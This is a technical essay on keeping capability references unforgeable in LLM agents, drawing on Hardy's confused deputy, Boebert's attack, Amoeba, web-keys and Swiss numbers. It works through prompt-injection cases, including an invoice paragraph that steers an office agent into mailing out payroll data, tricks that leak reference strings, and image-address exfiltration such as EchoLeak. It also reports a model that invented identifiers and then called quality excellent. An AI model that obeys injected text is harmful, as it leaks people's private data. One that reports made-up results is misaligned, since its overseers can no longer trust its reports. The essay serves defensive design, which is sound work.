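# Keeping capability references unforgeable when a language model reads and writes them

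## Capabilities, agents and injected text: the background

In computer security, a capability is a reference that names a resource and gives whoever holds it the right to use that resource. A program that holds a capability to a file can open the file without an identity or password check. Security therefore depends on programs being unable to make up capabilities that nobody gave them. This is harder to guarantee in an AI agent because the language model inside it reads and writes text. Any reference the model works with appears to it as text, alongside text that strangers wrote.

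Levy traces the word "capability" to 1966 in *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of his 1984 book on capability computers. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it that year in their design for a hypothetical supervisor, the core program that shares one machine among many computations. They wanted one mechanism for several problems, including sharing between processes, protecting processes from one another, and naming objects. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) models a reference as an inseparable combination of the designation of an object, the permission to access it, and the means of access.

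### Names checked against a list

Most operating systems keep a file's name separate from the right to open it. Anyone may type the name, but the system stores an access control list for each file, which records the users who may open it. When a program asks for the file by name, the system looks up which user the program runs for and checks whether the list allows that user to open it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access control lists and capabilities differ in how rights are transferred and in how a program refers to a file. An access control list holds references from the file to its users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, normally a shared set of names such as file paths. A capability is a reference from the program to the file, and can serve as both pointer and permission. Many people in the field have taken the two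 designs to be equivalent because both can represent the same table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access control list stores one column and a capability list stores one row. The paper's objection is that this table leaves out both how rights are transferred and how programs refer to files.

Another drawback of the list is that administrators have to keep it current. They therefore list user accounts, which seldom change, rather than individual running programs, which start and stop all day. As a result, every program a user starts gets all of that user's permissions.

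Miller compares two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell passes the program `cp` two strings. To open the files those strings name, `cp` needs the right to read and write any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` the open connections, which Unix calls file descriptors. `cat` needs no file names and no other access. Ordinary Unix runs both programs with all of the user's rights, but only `cp` needs access to the user's whole file system.

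Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a door with no lock that opens by magic when a worthy person walks up. The visitor has no key to choose, so they cannot show which of their several rights they are using.

### Hardy's compiler

An accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, is the classic example of why a resource's name should be joined to the right to use it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called "a nearly true story" about the accident.

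Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Hardy and his colleagues gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files anywhere in SYSX. The directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

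Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reason to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the code, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its license.

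Tymshare patched the system by adding a call that let the compiler declare whether it was making a request under its own license or the user's rights. Some applications soon needed more than two such sources of authority, and programs also needed rights over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two parties and could not keep the two apart. The term "confused deputy" now means a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

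Capabilities prevent this accident. The compiler holds a capability to the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. For debugging output, the user passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot pass one, and typing (SYSX)BILL doesn't give access to the file because the compiler no longer turns names into files.

Miller and colleagues caution that separate capabilities help only a program that keeps track of what each one is for. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy.

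### What makes a reference unforgeable

Hardy's solution assumes that the user cannot forge a capability to the billing file. Miller makes this requirement exact by listing every way one object, Bob, can get a reference to another, Carol. Bob may have held the reference from the start, created Carol, been given the reference by its creator when it was created, or received it in a message from an object that already held references to both. Because these are the only ways, all access comes from earlier access, and an auditor can put an upper limit on what a program will ever reach by tracing which objects hold references to which others.

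Plain data is not restricted in this way. A program can have any number it can work out, and Miller's examples are the number 7 and somebody's private key. C++ lets a program convert an integer into a pointer, so arithmetic becomes a fifth way to obtain a reference.

Lecture notes from UNSW (2002), the University of New South Wales, sort the classical protections by what does the protecting: software, hardware or obscurity.

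- The system can keep the real references in a protected table, so that a program only ever gives a position in the table.
- Hardware or a language runtime can tag references as distinct from data; in the hardware version that the UNSW notes describe, modifying a capability switches its tag off, and only the kernel can switch a tag on.
- The reference can be a random string too long to guess (a Swiss number), which anyone who knows it can use.

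Tables and tags both need a machine that distinguishes references from ordinary data. According to Miller and colleagues, nearly all capability systems make that distinction in the kernel or the runtime. The exceptions are what they call password capability systems, where a capability is an ordinary string of bits and can be sent anywhere data can.

### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read files, run commands or send mail. The model requests tool calls, and the host carries them out. The host is the ordinary program that runs the model and keeps its state.

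The host works in a loop. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads to produce its next output: standing instructions from the developer, the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and the results of earlier steps. It sends the context to the model, which returns text that may be a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and arguments. If so, the host parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and repeats the loop. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, write the call as a pair (*t*, **a**) of tool and arguments, and call it a proposal because it has no effect until the host acts on it.

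They also point out that this is Hardy's problem again. The host has the user's privileges, and the model picks the names on which those privileges act. Those privileges can be broad. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that users often give coding agents a whole project directory. Such a directory may contain passwords and access keys that the task doesn't need.

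### Why injected text works

Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. Odersky and colleagues distinguish two forms: direct injection, where the request to the agent is itself hostile, and indirect injection, where the request is benign but a tool returns content containing hostile instructions, such as a web page or a file. The indirect form is the relevant one for an agent with an honest user. Here, "injected text" means instructions that an attacker has placed in content the agent reads.

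An operating system can hold commands and data in separate places, but a language model's host joins the user's request and a stranger's document into a single sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers show where the document begins and ends, and developers train models not to follow instructions that come from outside. But the markers are part of the same input, and the training produces only a tendency, which an attacker can try to overcome with different wordings. Nor can the model ignore every sentence in a document that reads like an instruction, because some contain the information the user wants, such as the line on an invoice that gives a payment deadline and an account number.

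Bouras and colleagues cite two studies in which injection attacks succeeded even though prompts ranked trusted instructions above untrusted ones. In one of them, Liu and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 84 percent against production coding editors. Separate classifiers that screen for injected text can raise false alarms and can fail against attackers who adapt to them.

In one experiment, a team of coding agents repaired five Python tasks with injected text in one of five places, such as a readme file, a source comment or command output. Three of the setups gave the agents either ambient authority or one global policy, and the attacker's action succeeded in 33 to 47 of 75 runs in each. In the fourth, the host checked every call against permissions it had fixed before any agent read the project's files, and the attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 75 runs. This check did not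 require the model to recognize the attack. The experiment covered only five tasks and one agent toolkit, so the rates may not carry over to other agents, but the difference between the setups is large.

### An office agent and a supplier's invoice

Consider an agent in the accounts office of a small company. It can reach three things: a folder of supplier invoices, a payroll folder, which it needs once a month to prepare payslips, and a mail sender. A clerk asks it to read a supplier's new invoice and mail the amount and the due date to the finance manager. The model's first tool call might look like this (formats vary):

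```
{"tool": "read_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "invoices/supplier-0417.txt"}}
```

The host reads the file and adds its contents to the context. Most of the file is an ordinary invoice, but an attacker has inserted a paragraph near the bottom saying that the company's auditors urgently need the current salary list, and that the assistant processing this invoice should mail the list to an address outside the company.

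If the model complies, its next call is the same text with `payroll/salaries.csv` in place of the invoice path. It then calls the mail sender with the salaries in the message body. Both calls are well formed, and an access control list would stop neither, because the agent runs under the clerk's account and the clerk is allowed to open the payroll folder.

Miller distinguishes permission, a direct right to use a resource, from authority, the ability to cause effects on it by any route, including through somebody else who has permission. If Alice may write to a password file and writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority over the file but no permission. The attacker who wrote the injected paragraph likewise has no permission on the payroll folder, but has authority to read it for as long as the model follows the paragraph's instructions.

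Suppose the host stops accepting file paths and instead gives the agent capabilities, granting only the invoice folder and the mail sender for the clerk's request. The injected paragraph can still name the payroll folder, but the agent can no longer open anything by name. The protection is weaker on payslip day, because the agent then legitimately holds the payroll folder and injected text may misdirect it into using the capabilities it has. Unforgeable references do not solve this key ring problem.

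Even in ordinary use, the protection lasts only as long as the model cannot produce a working reference to the payroll folder. Hardy's compiler could keep its capability to the statistics file in a form that no user could type, but the model can only refer to a folder in its tool calls with a string of characters. It may have copied that string from the host's list, misremembered it from an earlier step, or picked it up from the last paragraph of the invoice.

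## Listing the ways a reference can fail once it is text

Once a reference is a string of characters, anything that carries text can carry it, including a mail message, a log file or a line in an invoice. Researchers argued for decades over whether capabilities can stop secrets from leaking, and much of that argument depends on this property. We can also use it to work out fairly systematically what can go wrong when a language model handles references.

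### Keys and object capabilities

People who disagree about capabilities often have different designs in mind. Miller and colleagues sort these designs into four models. The first two are access control lists and capability lists, which they treat as the columns and rows of the same table. In the third, capabilities are keys to locked resources, and people may copy their keys for anyone they like. In the fourth, the object-capability model, a capability is a reference from one object to another, and objects interact only by sending messages along such references. They say this last model describes the vast majority of capability systems that people have built.

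| Question | Access control lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey the right to use it? | No | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Can holders of rights create new holders as the system runs? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Does each holder manage its own set of rights? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
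| Must a program select the right it is using? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a resource hold rights itself? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Must the giver of a right have access to the receiver? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |

The paper adds a seventh property, the ability to create new resources while the system runs. All four models have it. The "POSIX capabilities" of Unix-like systems lack it because they are a fixed set of flags. One of these flags, for example, allows changing the owner of any file.

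The last two rows distinguish keys from object capabilities. Suppose Alice wants Bob to print a document. With keys, she can give Bob a copy of her key by any means she likes. With object capabilities, she needs a reference to Bob before she can send him anything, and she sends the document's reference in the message asking him to print it, so Bob learns what the reference is for when he receives it. To be able to end his access later, Alice can instead send him a reference to a forwarding object, which passes his messages to the document until she tells it to stop.

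A Swiss number only partly fits each of these two models. Like an object capability, it names a resource and conveys the right to use it. But it has the weakness of keys, because Alice can give it to anyone she can send text to.

### Boebert's attack and the reply

In 1984 Boebert argued that a pure capability machine could not enforce two standard military rules: nobody reads a resource classified above their clearance, and nobody writes to one classified below it. His argument, as Miller and colleagues reconstruct it, has two users, Alice with low clearance and Bob with high clearance, and two memory segments, Low and High. An oracle hands out capabilities according to the rules, so both users may read Low but only Alice may write to it.

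1. Alice takes her capability to write to Low and stores it in the Low segment.
2. Bob, who may read Low, reads the capability out.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses Alice's capability to write it into Low, where she can read it.

The oracle never granted anything it should have withheld. In *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, Kain and Landwehr (1987) concluded that a system cannot enforce the military policy if the same rules govern passing capabilities and copying data. They also complained that published designs often did not explain how rights spread.

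Miller and colleagues accept the attack but argue that it applies only where users can send a capability anywhere they can send data. In capability operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS, reading data and reading capabilities are separate operations. The oracle can therefore let Bob read data from Low but not capabilities, which stops the attack at the second step. The paper cites a formal proof that any capability system with independent controls on the two kinds of transfer can enforce confinement, which means keeping a program from passing on what it has been given.

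In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert with a short program. A customer, Cassie, runs two programs she doesn't trust, Q with secret clearance and Bond with top secret clearance. She gives Q an object that writes to a shared variable and Bond an object that reads from it, so numbers can flow from Q up to Bond but not back. Because the variable accepts only integers, capabilities cannot pass in either direction. The paper also quotes Boebert's 2003 comment that his argument was "no more than an offhand remark".

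Cassie's program depends on a capability not being an integer, but a Swiss number is an integer. If the system used Swiss numbers, Q could take the number that gives write access to one of its own files and write it into the shared variable. Bond would read the number and use it to send secrets down to Q. Cassie's code, though unchanged, would no longer confine anything. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds for some password capability systems, such as the distributed operating system Amoeba, but add that the designers of other such systems found ways around the problem.

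### The context as a channel

A model's context doesn't store references separately from other text, which is the property Boebert assumed. An invoice can add any string to the context, and the model can copy that string into a tool call. The model can also send a string from the context out in the body of an email, a file name or a search query.

On payslip day, when the office agent legitimately holds the payroll folder, the injected invoice attack follows Boebert's almost step by step. The attacker cannot read the payroll but can write into a document that the agent reads. An e-mail address is a crude capability, since anyone who knows it can write to the mailbox. The attacker puts an address in the invoice, the agent reads it as it should, and the agent later mails the salaries there. A better reference to the payroll folder would not help, because the address was the reference that crossed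 the boundary.

Text channels also break the auditor's method of tracing references, which assumes that all access comes from earlier access. If references are text, the auditor also has to account for everyone who can add text to the model's input or read its output.

### The same model on different machinery

An agent doesn't necessarily have to accept the weaknesses of keys. In *Comparing capability systems* (March 2026), Karp asked members of cap-talk, a mailing list on capability security, to help him list the types of capability system. He belongs to a group writing a specification for delegating permissions to, by and between AI agents. His own list had object references, opaque tokens and certificates.

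Miller replied that there were at least two independent dimensions. One is the access-control model, for which he pointed to the four models above. The other is what he called the implementation substrate, which can be an operating system, hardware, a programming language, a live cryptographic protocol between machines, or certificates that work offline. A designer can therefore choose an access-control model without choosing a substrate, and can use different substrates in different parts of one system. In an agent, the host can keep true object references internally and translate them into text only for the language model. Security then depends on what the host or server does with a string when it comes back.

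In the same thread, Shapiro gave the example of attacks that read another program's memory by exploiting work that modern processors do in advance. An attacker who reads a Swiss number this way can use it, because knowing the bits is enough. In KeyKOS an attacker might also read the bits of a capability, but no operation turns those bits back into something the kernel accepts. He noted one weak point, where objects are loaded back from storage. Karp wondered whether an attacker could instead force the bits into place with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. Shapiro answered that in Coyotos, another capability operating system, bits count as a capability because they are in slots that only the kernel can reach, so he thought the attack would have to run inside the kernel.

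An attacker needs much less skill to get a string out of a language model, since a persuasive paragraph may be enough. But the remedy is the same. The host can make a string's authority depend entirely on an entry in a list that the model cannot write to.

### Five failures

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk state two conditions for controlling authority with capabilities. A principal (a user or a piece of code) must be unable to guess or compute a capability it is not authorized to use. It must also be unable to receive such a capability from somebody else.

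Forgery in the strict sense violates the condition on generating, because the agent produces a working reference that nobody gave it. Unforgeability is a claim about what the system makes impossible, so a model that generates such a reference by accident disproves the claim as fully as an attacker would.

The simplest failure is that an attacker guesses a reference. Suppose the host calls the invoice folder `folder-1` and the payroll folder `folder-2`, and for the clerk's request it gives the model references only to `folder-1` and the mail sender. The injected paragraph can include an instruction to open `folder-2`. If the host accepts that name from any agent, the forgery succeeds. An attacker who can reach the file server directly can skip the model and try thousands of names with a script.

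A long, random string can still leak and be replayed. On payslip day the payroll folder's Swiss number is in the context, and the injected paragraph asks the assistant to quote its "document reference" in a reply to the supplier. The next morning the attacker presents the number to the file server and reads the salaries, with no agent involved. The string could also have leaked through a log or a saved transcript. This breaks the condition on receiving, but it is not forgery, since the reference is genuine. One response is to tie the reference to its holder. *A distributed capability-based architecture for the Transform model* (Sandhu and Suri, 1993) does this by putting the holder's identity inside the capability. The designers of OAuth, a common protocol for letting one web service act on another, also worried about leaked tokens. Karp recalls that they added a secret for the client program,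 a choice he blames for "all kinds of problems".

Misdirection breaks neither condition. When the injected paragraph gets the salaries mailed out on payslip day, the model uses only references that the host gave it. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack, even in a minimal programming language. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the resource, as Hardy's user did with the billing file, but they do not stop every attack in which the designation is implicit. Rajani and colleagues also find restrictions on programs under which capabilities are enough, but admit that these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking the provenance of values works with fewer restrictions, which is why defenses against misdirection are based on where the model's choice came from.

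A model can miscopy a reference without any attacker involved. Suppose the host has issued `k7f2` for the invoice folder and `k7t2` for the payroll folder, and the model writes `k7t2` when it means `k7f2`. If the agent holds both, the model has mistakenly chosen among genuine references. The call succeeds on the wrong folder and nobody sees an error, so a payroll file may be attached to an email about an invoice. If the agent was never given `k7t2`, the same slip is accidental forgery. If the miscopied string matches no issued reference, the call only fails and has to be retried.

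In the last failure, the model invents a plausible handle. The clerk asks the agent to add this month's total wage bill to its mail, forgetting that the agent has no access to the payroll. The model has seen `folder-invoices` in its context and writes `folder-payroll`, because an office with one probably has the other. If the host looks names up in a list that all agents share, the folder opens, and the model has forged a reference to fulfil the clerk's request. The model is continuing a pattern it has seen, unlike an attacker who keeps guessing to reach a particular resource. Readable, regular names make the model's first attempt likely to succeed.

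Models invent identifiers, at least when nothing constrains them. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a manufacturing platform on which Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, had twelve analysis tools that accepted any string. When asked about defects at a bonding station, the model made up an identifier. The query returned no rows, and the model reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43 percent of the identifier values. The experiment covered one model on one platform with unconstrained parameters, so the rate is weak evidence about other agents. The risk of misreading an empty result is more general. In the office, if the host answered `folder-payroll` with an empty listing, the model could report a wage bill of zero.

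The problem is common enough that *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, has an error category for invented identifiers, names and web addresses. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a resolver that rejects any call that doesn't match a registered tool and the types of its declared arguments. That catches invented tools and argument names, but it would not by itself catch the bonding-station error, because a made-up identifier is still a valid string. To catch that error, the host has to check the value against the references it has issued.

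### What each design should prevent

The three designs differ in what the model's string is and who looks it up. With a Swiss number, the string is the reference. With an opaque handle alone, the string is a meaningless label, which the tool's server looks up in a list that may serve many agents. With host-side resolution, the host looks up the label in that agent's own handle table and sends the real reference onward, so the real reference never reaches the model. The last two designs are easy to combine, since a host-side table can also use opaque labels.

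The entries below follow from how the designs work, but they still need to be tested. They assume that a failed lookup returns an error rather than an empty result.

| Failure | Swiss number | Opaque handle looked up by a server | Host-side resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (forgery) | Prevented if the string is long and random enough | Prevented only if the label is long and random or the server checks the caller | A guess reaches at most what the same agent already holds |
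| Leakage and replay (not forgery) | Not prevented: anyone who has the string and can reach the server can use it | Prevented only if the server checks the caller | A leaked handle is useless outside that agent |
| Misdirection (not forgery) | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Miscopying (forgery only if the result works and the agent was never given it) | The altered string almost certainly matches nothing, but a long string gives more chances to slip | A slip in a short label may reach another agent's resource | A slip may reach another of the agent's own resources, but no one else's |
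| Invention (forgery if the handle works and the agent was never given it) | The invented string almost certainly matches nothing | No pattern to continue, but a short label may match by chance | The host rejects any handle missing from the agent's table |

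## Using unguessable strings as references

The simplest way to protect a reference made of text is to make it too long and too random for anyone to guess. A file server draws a large random number, stores it beside the payroll folder, and from then on opens the folder for whoever presents the number. In outline:

```
def mint(resource, rights):
    number = secrets.token_hex(16)         # 128 random bits
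    table[digest(number)] = (resource, rights)
    return number

def look_up(number):
    return table.get(digest(number))       # no entry: refuse
```

The digest is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The server stores digests so that a thief who copies its table gets no references the server will accept.

Cloud Atomic Lab's *Distributed Capabilities via Cryptography* (2018) recommends a 256-bit number, an encrypted connection, and a comparison that takes the same time whether or not the number is right. A comparison that stops at the first wrong character rejects a bad guess slightly sooner than a nearly correct one, so an attacker who times the answers could work out the number one character at a time. Looking the number up by its digest largely prevents this attack, because similar numbers have unrelated digests.

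### From Amoeba to the web

In 1986 Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse described "sparse capabilities" for the distributed operating system Amoeba. Valid capabilities are so rare among the possible bit patterns that a random pattern almost never works. Each capability has 128 bits in four fields.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Server port | 48 | Identifies the service that manages the object |
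| Object number | 24 | Gives the object's position in that service's table |
| Rights | 8 | Has one bit for each operation the holder may perform |
| Check field | 48 | Shows that the server issued this combination |

When a server creates an object, it draws a random 48-bit number *C* and stores it in its table. The owner's capability has all eight rights bits switched on and *C* itself in the check field. To give a colleague read-only access, the owner sends the capability to the server with the reduced rights *R*, and the server computes a new check field, *f*(*C* XOR *R*), where *f* is a one-way function and XOR flips the bits of *C* wherever *R* has a 1. When someone presents the restricted capability, the server looks up *C*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the check field. A colleague who switches on the "write" bit would need a new check field to match, and cannot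 compute one without *C*.

Amoeba also had a variant in which clients could weaken a capability without contacting the server. Close, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, objected that this hides mistakes, because the strong capability works everywhere the weak one does. If a host means to give the office agent a read-only reference to the invoice folder but gives it the read-write one, every read test still succeeds, and nobody notices the mistake until the recipient is an attacker.

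A closely related design, the password capability, pairs an object's name with a random password. The system records which rights each password conveys, so the capability needs no rights field that a holder could alter. One object can have several passwords, and the system can delete one without affecting the others. Monash University dates its work on password capabilities to 1982, when Chris Wallace led the project with Mark Anderson and Ronald Pose.

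The Monash group built its first system on custom hardware, but the idea also works on ordinary machines. The Mungi operating system is one example. *Capability-Based Protection in the Mungi Operating System* (Vochteloo, Russell and Heiser, 1993) describes the tree in which Mungi stores capabilities long term. Lopriore's *Access right management by extended password capabilities* proposes a form of password capability that can specify any combination of rights and lets its holder generate further capabilities from it.

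The term "Swiss number" comes from E, a programming language for objects that work together across a network. It refers to the popular idea that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use it. E's objects live in processes called vats. When a vat first gives out a reference to one of its objects, it generates an unguessable number to represent that object. The reference sent to another vat contains a fingerprint of the hosting vat's public key, some network addresses where that vat might be found, and the Swiss number. The receiving vat tries the addresses and checks that whoever answers holds the matching private key. It sends the Swiss number only after setting up an encrypted connection.

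Miller explains that the Swiss number stops outsiders from using the object, and the key stops an impostor from posing as it. Without the key, a program may present the Swiss number to the wrong party and so give it away, which is the first weakness that Cloud Atomic Lab lists. An attacker can exploit this in an agent by using the injected paragraph in the invoice to claim that the file server has moved and give a new address. If the model chooses the address as well as the number, it may send the payroll folder's number to the attacker. The host should therefore fix which server each tool contacts.

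An E vat can also write the three parts as a string, which one operator can read to another over the phone. Miller leaves safe delivery to whoever carries the string. When a language model carries it, the string's safety depends on the model's context and every place that context is sent.

Close, in *Web-key* (2008), adapted the technique to ordinary browsers. A password for a web mail account opens the whole account, and Close wanted users to be able to give another application one mail folder and nothing else. A web-key is a web address with the secret at the end, after a `#`:

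```
files.example/app/#mhbqcmmva5ja3
```

Browsers do not send the part after the `#`, called the fragment, to the server when they request a page. They also leave it out of the Referer header, a line in each request that names the page the user came from. Otherwise, a user who clicked a link in a private email could reveal the email's URL to the linked site. Current browsers shorten the Referer by default when a link leads to another site, so the leak is smaller than it was in 2008.

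Since the server does not receive the fragment, it first returns the same skeleton page for every web-key. A script in that page reads the secret and sends it in a second request, which fetches the real content. The script puts the secret in the query string because one browser of the time removed query strings before reporting visited addresses to a phishing-detection service, though other browsers reported the whole address.

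Later designs separate the secret token from the address. ariadne.space's *Demystifying Bearer Capability URIs* describes a URI format that lists the address and the token side by side. The client sends the token in the Authorization header, which keeps it out of Referer headers and server logs.

These measures address leaks from browsers and servers but do little to prevent leaks by a language model. The model's context holds the complete web-key, including the fragment, so the model can copy all of it into an email. A web-key may also not work for an agent, because a simple fetching tool that runs no scripts receives the skeleton page and never sends the secret.

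### The odds of guessing

Suppose a server has *L* live references, each drawn uniformly at random from 2^*b* possible values. One guess succeeds with probability *L*/2^*b*, so an attacker needs about 2^*b*/*L* guesses on average to find a working reference. *L* matters because the attacker may be willing to accept any resource on the server.

A six-character reference made of lower-case letters and digits has 36^6 possible values, or about 2.2 billion (equivalent to 31 bits). If the server has 10,000 live references, about one guess in 218,000 succeeds. The table compares this with longer references, again with 10,000 live.

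| Reference | Average guesses needed | At 1,000 guesses a second | At 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six characters (31 bits) | 218,000 | Under 4 minutes | 15 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^15 | 58,000 years | 350 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^34 | 10^24 years | 6 × 10^27 years |

The last column assumes a rate limit: the server refuses further attempts from an address after ten failures in a minute. An attacker with a thousand addresses can still find a six-character reference in about 22 minutes. A limit on failures across all addresses would prevent that, but an attacker could then use up the allowance and block legitimate programs. Rate limits therefore help to slow down and detect attacks, but they do not make up for a short reference.

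Close considers 64 bits enough for many applications. With fewer than a million live references and a server that handles one request per millisecond, Close calculates that an attacker would have to saturate the server for 292 years to have a 50 percent chance of guessing a reference. The exact figure is about 405 years, because Close adds up the chances of the individual guesses, which slightly overstates the attacker's odds. Tennison asks for at least 120 bits in *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, a web standards body. A version 4 UUID, a common type of random identifier, meets this requirement with 122 random bits.

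These times assume that the attacker has to submit each guess to the server, which Amoeba's restricted capabilities do not guarantee. Someone with a read-only capability knows *R* and the result of *f*(*C* XOR *R*), so if *f* is public they can test values of *C* on their own machine. At a billion tries a second, they could try all 2^48 values in about 78 hours and then forge a capability with full rights. Computers in 1986 were far too slow for this, but a designer who copies the scheme today should make *C* at least 128 bits long.

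The extra length adds little overhead for software but is less convenient for a language model, which has to reproduce every character. A 128-bit number takes 32 characters in hexadecimal, or 22 if the encoding uses upper and lower case letters, digits and two symbols.

### Why code has to do the minting

The formula holds only if every value is equally likely, which is not true of strings a language model generates. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) and samples from that distribution, which usually favors a few tokens heavily. A string that looks random to a person may therefore be one the model generates often.

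In *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the AI security company Irregular measured how strong these habits are by asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one password appeared 18 times. The passwords still mixed letters, digits and symbols, and strength meters rated one of them at around 100 bits.

Irregular then estimated the passwords' entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which *b* bits correspond to 2^*b* equally likely values. For Claude's passwords, it counted how often each character appeared at each position. More than half of the passwords began with "G", and the first character had about 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for an even choice among 70 characters. All 16 characters together had about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random password.

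For GPT-5.2, the company could estimate password entropy from the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI's interface reveals the five most likely tokens at each step. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy instead of the expected 120, so guessing it would take about a million tries. At one position, the digit 2 had a probability of 99.7 percent.

These are rough estimates. The Claude figure comes from 50 answers to a single prompt, and the GPT-5.2 figure from a single response. Both are sums of estimates for each character position and don't fully account for how one character depends on another. Newer models may also have different biases.

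But the figures probably overstate how hard the model's references would be to guess, because entropy is an average and an attacker tries the most likely value first. In Irregular's Claude sample, 18 of the 50 passwords were identical. If a host let that model generate ten references in the same way, the chance that at least one would match that password is about 99 percent. Different resources could also end up with the same reference. Two passwords picked at random from the sample match about one time in eight, so the reference for the invoice folder might also open the payroll folder.

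Raising the temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, does not solve the problem. Irregular ran the main test at 0.7. At 1.0, the highest value Claude allows, the most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

Developers may end up with such secrets without asking for them. Coding agents can call a secure random generator with one command, but Irregular found that several sometimes composed passwords themselves. The choice could depend on a single word. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used a generator when told to "generate" a password, but composed one itself when told to "suggest" one. Irregular also shows a web service written by a coding agent, with a default API key that the model had made up. An API key is a bearer reference because the service accepts it from anyone. An auditor should search generated code for hardcoded secrets and replace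 any they find.

If a model generates the references, an attacker can also use injected text to choose the string, and better randomness would not prevent this. For example, if an invoice contains an instruction to label the next shared folder with a certain 32-character code, and the model complies, the attacker already knows the reference.

The host or server should therefore generate every reference in its own code, using the operating system's secure random generator. The random functions that programming languages provide for games and simulations are unsuitable because someone who has seen enough of their output can predict the rest.

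### Where the string can leak

Even a perfectly random reference stops protecting the payroll folder once a stranger has a copy. Tennison explains that web addresses leak easily because most software does not treat them as secrets. Servers write them to logs, and browsers keep them in the history and may copy that history to other devices. Scripts from other companies can read the address of the page they run in. Some browsers send visited addresses to a central service that checks for phishing. A stray space can make a browser treat a pasted address as a search query and send it to a search engine. If a crawler picks up a leaked address, the private page may appear in search results.

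An agent adds new ways for the string to leak. Suppose the host puts the payroll folder's Swiss number into the context on payslip day. If another company runs the model, the host sends that company the context with every model call, so in a run of twenty calls, a number added before the third is sent eighteen times. How long the provider keeps the requests and which of its staff may read them depend on the contract and the account settings, and the office cannot verify either from its own machines.

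The host usually saves a transcript too, so developers can debug failures. Transcripts often end up in places with looser access rules than the payroll folder, such as a monitoring service, a bug report or a collection of test cases. When a run outgrows the context, many hosts have the model summarize the earlier steps and continue from the summary. The summary may repeat the number in full because the agent still needs it. If the host also saves notes between sessions, the number may turn up again in next month's run. Deleting the original message doesn't delete these copies.

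A web address is an especially useful way for an attacker to make the model leak the secret number. The server receives the whole query string even if the requested page does not exist, and many chat interfaces load images automatically. An attacker can therefore inject text that instructs the model to include an image whose address ends with the number. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

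In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. The attack began with an email containing injected text. If the assistant later retrieved that email while answering a question from the recipient, the injected text could make the assistant put internal data from its context into an image address. The browser then requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure. A Swiss number in the same context could have leaked the same way.

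Filters catch some of these leaks. Close points out that the fixed format of web-keys makes it easy to write a program that removes them from server logs. A host can do the same for transcripts and outgoing messages if every reference starts with a recognizable prefix, such as `officeref_`. The prefix does not make guessing easier, because the random part stays the same length. Filters work well against accidental leaks, but an attacker can ask the model to write the random part backwards or put a dash after each character, and a search for the exact format will miss it.

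Miller's account of untrusted machines suggests a way to estimate the damage. A misbehaving vat can misuse every reference that anyone gave to any object inside it, but no others, so a cautious programmer treats the whole vat as a single suspicious object. An auditor should treat the context the same way, assuming that anyone who wrote part of it may obtain every Swiss number in it, and list what those numbers give access to. For the clerk's ordinary request, the list contains the invoice folder and the mail sender, and on payslip day it also contains every salary in the company.

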